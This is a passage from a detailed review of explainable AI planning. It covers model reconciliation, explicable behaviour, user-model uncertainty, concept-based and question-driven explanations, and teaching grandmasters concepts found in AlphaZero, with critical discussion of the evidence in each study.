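| Model patch | Every difference between M^R and M^R_h | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Plan patch | Every difference that concerns an action in the plan | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan the cheapest | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain | 1 |
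| Minimally monotonic | The fewest that make it the cheapest and keep it so | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | 2 |

A plan patch can leave out the fact that the user needs, even though it seems like a natural compromise. The commander needs to know that debris blocks the short path, but a plan patch would describe only the route that the robot took, because the robot's plan contains no action on the short path. A plan patch can also include facts that the user doesn't need, and for Fetch it includes all three.

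When the user thinks the robot's plan is impossible, the robot has to show that it works, but that may not be enough. If the commander wrongly believes that rubble blocks the robot's route, the robot can say that the route is clear, but another mistake on the commander's map may still make a different route look shorter.

### Searching for the shortest explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, the planner searches through versions of the user's model.

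1. It puts M^R_h in a queue, with no corrections attached.
2. It takes out the model with the fewest corrections and works out the cheapest plan in it.
3. If the robot's plan costs no more than that, it stops and gives the user the corrections attached to this model.
4. Otherwise it makes a new model for each remaining difference from M^R by correcting that difference alone. It adds the models it has not yet seen to the queue and returns to step 2.

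The planner takes models with fewer corrections from the queue first, so the first one that succeeds gives the shortest explanation. To save time, it first tries corrections that concern an action in the robot's plan or in the current model's optimal plan, because no other correction can change how those two plans compare. For Fetch, the search checks only the user's original model and then at most three single corrections.

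The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from M^R and looking for the largest set of differences that the robot can safely leave unexplained. Fetch can omit either of the two requirements for moving, but not both, and it cannot omit that tucking lowers the torso, so it has to state two facts. Once a set of omissions makes the plan fail or look suboptimal, the search skips every larger set that contains it.

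Chakraborti and colleagues tested these searches on standard planning problems, four in each of three domains. They created the user's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from a copy of the robot's model.

| Domain | Differences between the models | Minimally complete explanation | Minimally monotonic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) | 10 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 |
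| Rover (planetary exploration) | 10 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Logistics (moving cargo) | 5 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |

The user needs to hear less than a third of what they don't know in BlocksWorld and Rover, but nearly all of it in Logistics, so how much the method shortens explanations depends heavily on the task. Random deletions are also a poor model of human misunderstanding, because real users have false beliefs as well as gaps in their knowledge, and their mistakes probably cluster around the machine's unusual features.

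The search slows as the number of differences between the models grows, because n differences allow 2ⁿ versions of the user's model and the planner has to solve a planning problem for each one it checks. On one BlocksWorld problem, the search took 18 seconds with 3 differences, 109 with 5, 600 with 7 and about 6,850, or nearly two hours, with 10. On another problem, the time rose only from 2 seconds to 48. In a separate test with ten other deletions from the user's model, no BlocksWorld search took much more than two minutes, so search time also depends heavily on which facts the user is missing.

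One remedy is to replace the full check in step 3 with quicker tests, such as whether the plan works and whether the user's expected plan has stopped working. On two Logistics problems, this cut the time by almost two thirds, but it returned three corrections when a complete explanation needed five.

Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, treat both models as sets of logical statements and look for the fewest statements from the robot's set that, added to the user's, imply the conclusion. Each failed attempt yields a group of statements, at least one of which must be in any successful explanation. The next attempt is the smallest selection that includes at least one statement from every group found so far. Their program clearly outperformed the 2017 search when explanations were long or the models were far apart, and it also works on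 problems outside planning. Better programs can help only so much, however, because deciding whether an explanation of at most a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which puts it in a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be even harder than NP-complete ones.

Researchers have also extended the method to tasks that have no solution. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) covers systems that combine separate steps with continuous quantities, such as the water level in a tank. The user believes that a plan exists when none does. To explain why there is no plan, the system searches for a set of constraints that cannot all hold, but that would no longer conflict if any one were dropped.

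### Contrast, selection and the listener in the formulas

Miller found that human explanations are contrastive, selective and social. Sreedharan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that model reconciliation was, to their knowledge, the only method of explaining plans that had all three properties. All three do appear in its formulas, though in a more limited form than in conversation.

The completeness requirement makes the explanation contrastive. If the plan is optimal in the corrected model, it is at least as good as every alternative the user could propose, so the robot doesn't have to guess the foil. It also doesn't have to list every cause, which Lipton thought such an open question required. One fact is enough for Fetch because the user already knows most of M^R, and the explanation only has to address the alternatives that look better in M^R_h.

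A complete explanation may still tell the user too much. Suppose the commander's map shows an east and a west corridor, both shorter than the robot's route, but debris blocks them. A complete explanation mentions both blockages. If the commander asks only about the east corridor, the robot needs to mention only that blockage. When the user names alternative plans, called explicit foils, the robot looks for the fewest corrections that make its own plan at least as good as each of them. The drawback is that the commander may then ask about the west corridor.

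Explanations are selective because E, the set of corrections given to the user, is kept small. Each correction adds something missing from M^R_h, the user's model of the system, or fixes something wrong in it. This fits the finding that speakers leave out what their listeners already know. But people also prefer explanations that cite abnormal causes rather than normal ones, and |E|, the number of corrections, doesn't reflect that preference.

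The method is social in the sense that the explanation depends on M^R_h, the user's model of the robot. Two users may need different explanations of the same plan, and a user whose model is already accurate needs none. Miller used "social" more broadly because he thought of explanation as a conversation, whereas in the basic method the robot explains once and doesn't use the user's reply.

### Doing what the user expects instead

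A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by behaving as the user expects, which researchers call explicable behaviour. An explicable plan π must work in M^R, and its cost in the user's model must be close to the lowest cost there (C(π, M^R_h) ≈ C*(M^R_h)). The plan may be far from the best one in M^R. To behave explicably, the rescue robot would clear the debris and take the short path. Sometimes no explicable plan exists. Fetch, for example, cannot do what its user expects because driving with its arm out may tip it over.

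Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the robot choose its plan and its explanation together. It looks for the combination that minimises

|E| + α × (C(π, M^R) − C*(M^R))

where π must work in M^R and be the cheapest plan in M^R_h + E. The first term is the length of the explanation and the second is the extra cost of departing from the robot's best plan. A high α makes extra cost matter more, so the robot keeps to its best plan and explains it. A low α makes the robot talk less and conform more, which might suit a rover on Mars with a poor radio link.

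Sreedharan and colleagues give an example in which the commander's map contains two mistakes. It shows an impassable passage near the goal as clear and a clear passage as blocked. The robot can correct both mistakes and take its best route. Or it can correct only the first and take another route, which is the best one on the half-corrected map but takes considerable effort because the robot must clear some rubble. If communicating takes enough effort, the robot should clear the rubble and say nothing, even though this plan is not quite the best on either the commander's map or the correct one.

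Plans from a later user study give an idea of the costs. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, report that the robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Intermediate plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction. Fully explicable plans needed none, but cost 16, nearly three times as much as the best plans. If these averages were three options for a single task, the formula would favour the best plan when α is above 0.5, the explicable plan when α is below about 0.13, and the intermediate plan in between. (This is only an illustration, since the averages come from different sets of maps.)

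It can make sense to mix the two approaches. After a software update, a robot might be able to perform complex new manoeuvres that would alarm its user. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that it could explain a few of them at a time and otherwise keep to its old behaviour. But the formula leaves out the effort of understanding an explanation, and it treats each task separately. Explicable behaviour doesn't correct the user's mistakes about the robot, so the robot may have to use a less efficient plan again on the next task, whereas it may need to explain a correction only once.

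### Two studies with people

The 2018 paper tested model reconciliation in a simulated rescue. In the first study, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans to a teammate whose map was faulty. They saw both the true map and the teammate's map, and explained each plan by marking changes on the teammate's map. Twelve participants had to show the teammate that the plan was correct and the best available, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. Ten others had to do the same using as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

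Chakraborti and colleagues take this as evidence that people explain plans in the way the theory describes, but the study's instructions weaken that evidence. The researchers had asked participants to mark differences on a map, so it is unsurprising that they did. The second group's instructions came close to defining a minimally complete explanation, so the result shows that people can produce one when asked. Without such instructions, the first group did not limit their explanations to what was needed, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers suggest that this was because the full lists were short and participants were not under time pressure.

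Participants were also more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the plan's cost with that of its alternatives. Others addressed only the alternatives they thought the teammate would consider. Some left out facts the teammate could work out by watching, such as that a corridor is clear when the robot has just driven through it.

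In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged the robot's plans on the same 12 maps. They earned 50 points for correctly saying whether a plan was the best or merely workable, lost 20 for a wrong answer and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who requested one received a model patch, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation at random, and the great majority then judged the plan correctly. They could also tell when a plan patch showed that a plan would work but not that it was the best.

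This is reasonable evidence that people can understand and use map corrections. It does not show that corrections work better than other kinds of explanation, such as a comparison of costs, because the study did not test any others. The participants in both studies were few and young, and the first group were students at the researchers' university. The researchers also supplied the faulty maps, so the robot had an exact record of what each commander had seen. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but every plan it proposed was workable, so the study did not test whether they would have noticed a bad one.

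The theory did not reliably predict when people would ask for explanations. About a third of the time, they asked even though the plan was already the best on their own map. About 40% of the time, they did not ask even though the plan was not the best on their map and should, according to the theory, have puzzled them. The points system probably encouraged some cautious people to ask more than they otherwise would, but it explains less convincingly why others did not ask.

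### Users are not optimal planners

Model reconciliation predicts what will puzzle a user by running a planner on M^R_h, the user's model of the system. This assumes that the user plans as well as the machine does, so it ignores the inference gap. For example, a commander who cannot find the shortest route on a map may accept a poor plan without question.

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest two ways to relax the assumption. The robot could treat a plan as explained once its cost is within some margin δ of the lowest cost in the user's model, or it could compare the plan only with the few best alternatives that the user is likely to think of. The margin helps with users who don't notice small differences. A user with a margin of 2, for example, would accept Fetch's extra action without an explanation. The margin doesn't help with users who make mistakes, since someone who miscounts the steps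 may reject the best plan even if their model is accurate. Using a few likely alternatives is more promising, but the robot would have to predict how the user searches for plans as well as what the user believes.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, accept that closing this gap is a separate task, which they call "inference reconciliation". The system can do it by answering questions, for example, or by simplifying the problem. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes one way to answer questions. If a user asks why the robot didn't go through the east corridor, the planner temporarily adds that route to M^R as a requirement and plans again. The user can then compare the two plans without working out the alternative. The paper describes this as arguably a special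 case of model reconciliation, but the planner changes its own model instead of correcting the user's.

Some users may not care whether a plan is optimal. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) criticises earlier work for concentrating on optimality. Its own method can explain any difference between the robot's and the user's models of the situation, even if it doesn't affect the choice of plan.

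### Equally short explanations are not equally useful

The basic method counts corrections, so it rates all explanations of the same length as equally good. In *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) compared explanations that were equivalent in the theory and found that people preferred those about the effects of actions.

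In principle, the designer can easily accommodate this by giving each kind of correction its own weight and having the search look for the explanation with the lowest total weight instead of the shortest one. But a general preference for effects won't settle every case. Fetch has two minimally monotonic explanations, each with one effect and one precondition, and only one of them answers a user who wonders why the robot didn't just crouch. To choose between them, the robot has to identify which alternative this user has in mind, which is again the problem of the unstated foil.

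## Explaining when the user's beliefs are unknown or put in other terms

Basic model reconciliation assumes that the robot has an exact copy of M^R_h, the user's model of the system, and that this copy is in the robot's own planning language. Researchers have dropped these assumptions one at a time, but each resulting method still requires some information about the user.

### Uncertainty about what the user believes

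In their book on explainable planning, Sreedharan and colleagues consider a robot that knows most of M^R_h but is unsure about a few statements in it. The robot gives each uncertain statement a probability. With k such statements, there are 2ᵏ possible user models. A conformant explanation is a single set of corrections that makes the robot's plan optimal in all of them. A conditional explanation includes questions, and the user's answers determine which corrections follow.

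Suppose two commanders take turns supervising the rescue robot, and the robot doesn't know which of them is on duty. Debris blocks six passages, any of which would give a shorter route than the robot's if it were clear. The day commander knows about the three blockages in the west wing, and the night commander knows about the three in the east wing.

| Explanation | Day commander | Night commander |
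|---|---|---|
| Fitted to a known commander | 3 corrections | 3 corrections |
| Conformant | 6 corrections | 6 corrections |
| Conditional | 1 question, 3 corrections | 1 question, 3 corrections |

Whoever hears the conformant explanation already knows half of it. In the conditional explanation, the robot first asks whether a certain passage in the east wing is open on the commander's map, and it can tell from the answer who is on duty.

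Asking the user questions saves less time when each answer reveals less. If a commander might know about any combination of the six blocked passages, there are 64 possible maps. The robot could ask six questions and find that the commander was missing a single fact, when listing all six blockages would have been quicker.

The robot could also accept some risk that its explanation will fail. The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the user models in which it works. If the day commander is on duty 80% of the time, an explanation that covers only the east wing has a robustness of 0.8 and needs three corrections, while the conformant explanation has a robustness of 1 and needs six. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) takes a similar approach to knowledge written as logical statements. It treats the system's knowledge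 as certain and its model of the user as a probability distribution.

The robot builds two models instead of checking all 2ᵏ. Every uncertain statement takes the value that makes the goal easier to reach in the first model, and the value that makes it harder in the second. If the robot's plan works in the harder model, it works in all of them. If no plan is better than the robot's in the easier model, none is better in any of the others.

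In one of the book's examples, the commander may or may not believe each of four statements, which gives sixteen possible commanders. Three corrections cover all sixteen, but one of them is that the robot needs its hands to clear rubble, which the real commander already knows. Sreedharan and colleagues think such redundancy could annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot.

In another example, the robot asks whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. If the commander says yes, the robot's plan is already the best in every model that remains possible, and it has nothing to explain. If the commander says no, the robot still has to give the whole conformant explanation. A standard search adds the costs of the two answers together, so it would never choose this question. The researchers therefore multiply the cost of the worse answer by a discount γ between 0 and 1:

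cost of the answers = cost of the better answer + γ × cost of the worse answer

If the full explanation takes three corrections and a question is weighted the same as one correction, the robot should ask when 1 + 0 + 3γ is less than 3, which means γ is below about 0.67. The formula leaves out the probability of each answer, even though the robot has estimated it, so the robot may ask a question to which the commander will almost certainly say no.

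Both kinds of explanation require a nearly complete user model. The robot must know which of the user's beliefs it is unsure about and be right about the rest. If the commander has a false belief that nobody thought to list, that belief will be missing from all 2ᵏ models.

### Learning which statements help

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that learns to predict only whether a user who has heard certain statements will find a given step understandable. It does not recover the user's model.

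They describe a warehouse robot that carries boxes to a chute. It visits a station both to recharge and to have fragile boxes inspected. A new employee who sees it go there with a full battery will probably be puzzled.

To train the program, the researchers show people the robot's movements along with some explanatory messages, and ask them to mark each step as understandable or not. From these labels the program learns a function L(step, M), which is 1 if people who have received the set of messages M will understand the step and 0 if they won't. To explain a new sequence of steps, the system looks for the set of messages that minimises

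C(M) + α × Σ(1 − L(step, M))

where C(M) is the cost of giving the messages, the sum counts the steps that would still be puzzling, and α sets how much each puzzling step matters.

The researchers tested this on three small simulated tasks and then on 45 people recruited online. All the participants first learned the same basic facts about the warehouse, then watched eight sequences, with messages starting after the first. The researchers excluded seven people who found nothing puzzling in the first sequence. A decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a series of tests, was trained on the other 38 people's labels and scored 0.935 in cross-validation, a check on data left out of training. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how often people were puzzled, because if they rarely were, a program that always predicted "understandable" would also score well.

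The tree predicted that people would understand the detour if told only that fragile boxes need inspection at the station. A minimally complete explanation would also have to state that this box was fragile, but people could apparently work that out from the detour. Ordinary model reconciliation misses this inference because it updates the user's model only with the robot's corrections.

The method needs a group of people who think like the user. In this study, the participants thought alike partly because the researchers had taught them the same facts. For more varied users, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest learning a separate predictor for each type of user and working out a new user's type from their first few labels. They also point out that the method doesn't require the messages to be true.

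### Adding only the detail that defeats the foil

Sometimes a user's understanding of a task is accurate but too simple. Suppose a robot on Mars could observe a sandstorm from a nearby vantage point but goes back to base first, and the operator at mission control asks why. The robot could answer that it needs a new battery pack to observe the storm for thirty minutes without interruption. If the operator had designed its decision-making software, the robot could just give the number of the battery pack it is carrying, because the designer would know that this type runs out too soon.

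*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) assumes that the user's model is a simplified version of the robot's, but that the robot doesn't know which simplified version the user has. A simplified model leaves out certain facts wherever they occur. If it leaves out the battery level, for example, taking a rock sample no longer requires any charge. Every plan that works in the full model also works in the simplified one, but the simplified model allows other plans that would fail in reality.

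The system explains its plan as follows.

1. It lists the facts that the user may not be considering. For a rover that collects rocks, these might be whether the battery is above 25%, 50% or 75%, and whether its storage is full.
2. The user proposes a foil, such as going straight to the rock without recharging.
3. The system keeps only the simplified models in which the foil works, since the user evidently thinks that it would.
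4. From these it takes the most simplified models, in which the user knows least, and looks for the smallest addition that makes the foil fail in all of them.

In the rover example, six models remain after step 3, and the system has to check only two of them in step 4. It then tells the user that sampling a rock requires a battery level above 75%, and leaves out the lower thresholds and the storage. The explanation also works for users who know more than the system assumed, because additional knowledge can only rule out more plans.

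If the user proposes several foils, the system has to find the fewest facts that together defeat them all. Deciding whether a given number of facts is enough is NP-complete. That is still hard, but probably easier than the general problem of finding a shortest reconciling explanation, which involves every plan the user might prefer and not only those the user has named.

The system has to know the foil and which facts the user might be missing, but not which ones the user is missing. It can even assume that the user knows none of them. If the user has false beliefs about those facts, the explanation will still show that the foil fails, but the user may still think that the robot's own plan is impossible. The book therefore suggests letting the user ask about individual steps. The 2018 method also works only when the foil fails, so it cannot explain why a workable alternative would be worse.

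A simpler model also gives the user less to reason about, which may help with the inference gap. A system can try to narrow this gap further by explaining one subgoal at a time, or by showing the user a worse plan that includes the action they wanted. But Sreedharan and colleagues admit that these strategies come from ways of making planning easier for computers. To choose among them properly, a system would have to predict how hard an explanation is for a person to follow, and they write that the field is far from able to do this.

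A system can also spread its explanation over time. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, imagine a voice assistant helping a man who has an early meeting, no coffee beans and a broken car. It mentions the beans when he is about to make coffee and the car when he needs to call a taxi. In a simulated rover task, people found explanations of this kind less mentally demanding than getting everything at the start. But the system needs the user's model to decide what to say at each step, so the method makes explanations easier to follow without addressing uncertainty about what the user believes.

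### Translating reasons into the user's concepts

The methods so far assume that the user understands the facts the system reasons with. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption and has the user provide the words for the explanation. The system can plan with a neural network or a simulator that nobody can read, as long as it can try out actions and observe the results.

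1. The user names concepts that seem relevant to the task. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, these might include being on a ladder or having a skull to the left.
2. From examples of game states with and without each concept, the system trains a classifier to detect it.
3. The user proposes a foil. The system simulates it and finds either the first action that fails or the total cost.
4. If an action fails, the missing condition could be any concept that is absent at that moment. The system tries the action in many similar states. Whenever the action works without one of these concepts, it rejects that concept as the missing condition.
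5. If the foil works but costs more, the system looks for concepts that make its actions expensive. It records the lowest cost it has seen for an action when those concepts are present, and continues until these minimum costs add up to more than its own plan costs.

In the researchers' example, the system's plan is to jump over a skull and fetch a key, at a total cost of 20. If the user asks why the character doesn't just walk left, the system replies that moving left requires there to be no skull on the left. If the user suggests attacking the skull (an action the researchers added to the game), it replies that attacking when there is a skull on the left costs at least 500.

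Classifiers make mistakes, so the system keeps a probability for each possible condition and rejects a condition only when its probability becomes very low. The researchers also measured confidence because an explanation in the user's own concepts could easily confirm what the user already believed about the task. If the system rejects every concept, it reports that the vocabulary is too small. It then needs new concepts, from the user or elsewhere.

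They tested the method on four failing foils in Montezuma's Revenge and on versions of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one version, pushing the box had a higher cost unless the player first turned on a switch. In another, pushing from pink cells had ten times the usual cost. The researchers chose the concepts for Montezuma's Revenge themselves, but those for Sokoban came from students who had played it. Six students suggested 25 concepts for the switch version, and seven suggested 38 for the pink-cell version. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average, and the system found the right condition or cost in every case. But for one foil it was only 51% confident, because the relevant concept was present in so many states that finding it wherever the action worked was weak evidence.

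In the first user study, students compared these concept-based explanations with shorter ones that only named the failing action or listed the cost of each step. For failing actions, 19 of 20 preferred the concept-based explanation, and for costs, 16 of 20 did. They rated the explanations they chose as only moderately complete, at 3.47 and 3.21 out of 5.

In the second study, students played the switch version of Sokoban without being told the rule. Whenever they broke it, they received an explanation and had to start again. One group read a sentence naming the missing condition. The other group saw a saliency map, a picture that highlights the areas most important to an AI player's decision. The highlighted areas always included the switch.

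| Explanation | Players | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition in words | 23 | 43.78 seconds | 35.87 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.24 seconds | 52.64 |

The difference is large, but the comparison favoured the new method because the written explanation included the rule players needed, while players who saw the map had to guess what the switch was for. The study is good evidence for explaining a failure in ordinary words, but it did not test whether people do better with their own words, because the participants were not the students who had suggested the concepts.

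The system has the user's words and foil, but no information about what the user believes. The researchers describe the method as a special case of model reconciliation in which the user's model is empty. The system's explanations could therefore include things an experienced player already knows.

### Inferring the disagreement from what the user says

A language model can match a user's words to a robot's records without separate training for each concept. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (January 2026) uses one in a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks in ordinary language why the robot can't do something, the language model identifies the action and object, then searches the robot's records in a fixed order until it finds a disagreement.

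| What the program checks | Example of a request | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot know this kind of object? | Grasp the pineapple | It does not know pineapples |
| Can it already do this? | Grasp the apple | It can, so there is no disagreement |
| Has it detected the object here? | Grasp the purple mug | It has not detected a purple mug |
| Is a condition for the action missing? | Pour into the green mug | It must first be holding a container |
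| None of these | Cut the apple | It has no training in cutting |

The user can also correct the robot. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can answer that the drawer is closed, and the program changes the robot's record. Basic model reconciliation corrects only the user, which would be a serious limitation here because a robot that relies on cameras will often be the one that is wrong.

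The researchers tested the program on 40 simulated conversations, running each three times. In 100% of runs, it correctly explained why the robot could not find an object, and in 78.79% it correctly identified the missing condition. Its suggestions for finding an object that the robot had missed were right in 78.12% of runs. A model that received only the camera image and general background did considerably worse on all three tasks, so the robot's records helped.

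Many of the mistakes about missing conditions came from odd names in those records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was named "ikea_bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes interpreted this as an IKEA bag. When the researchers added a dictionary of unusual names, accuracy on these explanations rose to 92.42%. The language model was small, so a larger one might need less help.

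These figures come from very few cases, including only 11 conversations about missing conditions. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, and the scores average the judgements of one researcher and the language model that had produced the explanations. These two judges agreed closely. The study shows that the program can often find the relevant disagreement, but no users took part, so it does not show that the explanations help the people who need the robot.

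The program also may not infer much about the user. Someone who asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup has revealed that they think there is a greenish cup and that the robot should be able to grasp it. The program only has to compare these two beliefs with the robot's records. It therefore doesn't need an explicit user model, but it relies on the user's question to supply the beliefs.

### Letting the user's questions do the work

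If questions reveal so much, a system might not need to model the user's beliefs. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* develops this idea furthest. The researchers, led by Benjamin Krarup at King's College London, first showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions. About 90% fitted one of seven types of contrastive question. But in the most common type, with 75 questions, people asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out. Almost any question about why a robot did something can be put this way, so the wording reveals little about what the person expected instead.

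The system turns each of the user's questions into a constraint, φ, on its own planning model, Π. The user then compares the plan for the restricted problem, Π × φ, with the original plan. In one example, two robots called Tom and Jerry have to move two pallets, and the original plan takes 20.003 minutes. The user asks why Tom doesn't load the second pallet. The system creates a new fact, "Tom has loaded the second pallet", which only that action can make true, and adds it to the goals, so any new plan must include the action. The new plan takes 23.502 minutes, which shows the user that their idea would take about three and a half minutes longer.

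The comparison can also suggest a reason. When the user asks why Tom sets up a shelf so early, the system tries a plan in which he does it at least eight minutes later. In that plan, Tom is in Jerry's way, and the whole job takes 7.5 minutes longer.

This approach requires much less guesswork because the system does not need M^R_h, an estimate of the user's reasoning ability, or a group of similar people. The user states the foil and can reject the plan if the answer is unconvincing, which matters because the planner may be wrong. When the researchers tested the system's speed with randomly generated questions, many of the questions on harder problems led to better plans than the original. One new plan was about a third shorter.

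For each problem tested, answering the median question added less than four seconds to the planning time. But the planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 of 840 restricted problems. A user who gets no answer cannot tell whether their suggestion is impossible or the planner ran out of time.

A literal answer may also miss the point of the question. When a user asked why Tom didn't set up a certain shelf, the planner produced a plan in which Tom set it up, never used it and then carried on as before. The user presumably wanted the shelf for some purpose. The researchers describe a more elaborate constraint that requires the action to contribute to a goal, but they note that a user may have aims that the system's goals don't include.

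A second plan also does not explain why it is worse. Miller complains that many systems accept contrastive questions but do not give contrastive explanations, which would identify the difference in causes between the two cases. In Krarup's final study, ten people saw the differences between plans highlighted and ten saw the plans without highlighting. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without, but several people in the first group still wanted the system to give the reasons behind its choices. Both groups could ask questions, so the study shows the value of highlighting but does not test whether asking is better than receiving an explanation fitted to the user. Asking also took time, with the first group spending an average of 24 minutes on a plan for moving two pallets.

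Even a clear question may not reveal the mistaken belief behind it. Sreedharan and colleagues imagine a warehouse robot that goes to a station because it is low on power. An employee who thinks its battery is full asks why it went there. The robot replies that it can recharge at the station, which leaves the employee confused. To give the right answer at once, the robot would need to know about the employee's belief. Otherwise the employee has to think of a second question.

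Proposing an alternative to a robot's plan is hardest for people who don't yet know what the robot can do. Krarup and colleagues expected "why" questions from users who already understood the task, but they cite studies in which less informed people asked other questions. People learning an unfamiliar tool mostly asked for definitions, and over 70% of the questions from people assessing an AI player of the computer game StarCraft were "what" questions.

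Other users will not ask at all, as often happened in the simulated rescue. A commander who doesn't realise that a floor is unsafe has no reason to ask about it. To mention the floor unprompted, the robot needs some idea of what the commander has missed.

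## Teaching people the system's own concepts through conversation

If a system's reasoning depends on a concept that nobody has named, users won't think to ask about it. A program that explains itself in the user's own words can at best report that those words are not enough. Been Kim and several colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that in such cases people will have to learn the system's concepts.

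The concepts people have (H) and the concepts a machine has (M) can be pictured as two overlapping sets. Translation works for the overlap, but not for M − H, the concepts that only the machine has. The usual example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move was exceptionally strong and surprised both Lee and the commentators.

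The size of M − H is hard to estimate. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network. But *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found that a chess-playing network became less human-like as it grew stronger. A surprising move doesn't prove that a new concept is behind it, since the program may simply have calculated further than people can. In that case the user faces the inference gap, which new vocabulary won't close.

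### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts in M − H and teach them to some of the world's best chess players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out sequences of moves and replies. Schut and colleagues took the line of play that the search preferred in a position and compared it with lines that it rated clearly worse. They assumed that some concept accounts for the preference, and that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. They wrote this direction as a list of numbers, v, and looked for the v that minimises

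‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a worse line. The product of v with either one measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the worse one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v. Keeping it small leaves most of them at zero, which removes irrelevant detail. An all-zero v would also satisfy the condition as printed, so the program presumably requires some minimum difference.

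This method yields many candidates that people already know or that apply to only one position, so the researchers narrowed the list in three ways.

1. They used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. This favoured concepts that AlphaZero had acquired late in its training.
2. They checked whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
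3. They tried to rebuild each v from patterns in the network's activity on grandmasters' games, and then from patterns in its activity on AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

About 17 in every thousand candidate concepts would pass the last two steps. Student programs trained on a concept's positions improved more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the concept's positions probably have something in common. "Novel" here means only that grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, match the concept poorly. Some player may still have had the idea.

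Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each first tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

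| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later sacrifice the queen and still gain an advantage. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. After studying this concept, the grandmaster solved two of four puzzles, up from none of four.

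The overall improvement, from a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half, is encouraging but weak evidence. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error calculated from their own counts is at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they suggest. They call the study a proof of concept and note that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the lessons may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. A control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to show whether teaching the specific concepts caused the improvement, but the researchers ran that comparison only with the student programs.

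It is also unclear whether the players learned anything they could put into words. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats to achieve strategic goals, but they concede that it may not be obvious what examples of the concept have in common. A chess player may be content to find better moves without being able to explain them, but a doctor who learned to choose treatments this way would be unable to explain those choices to a patient.

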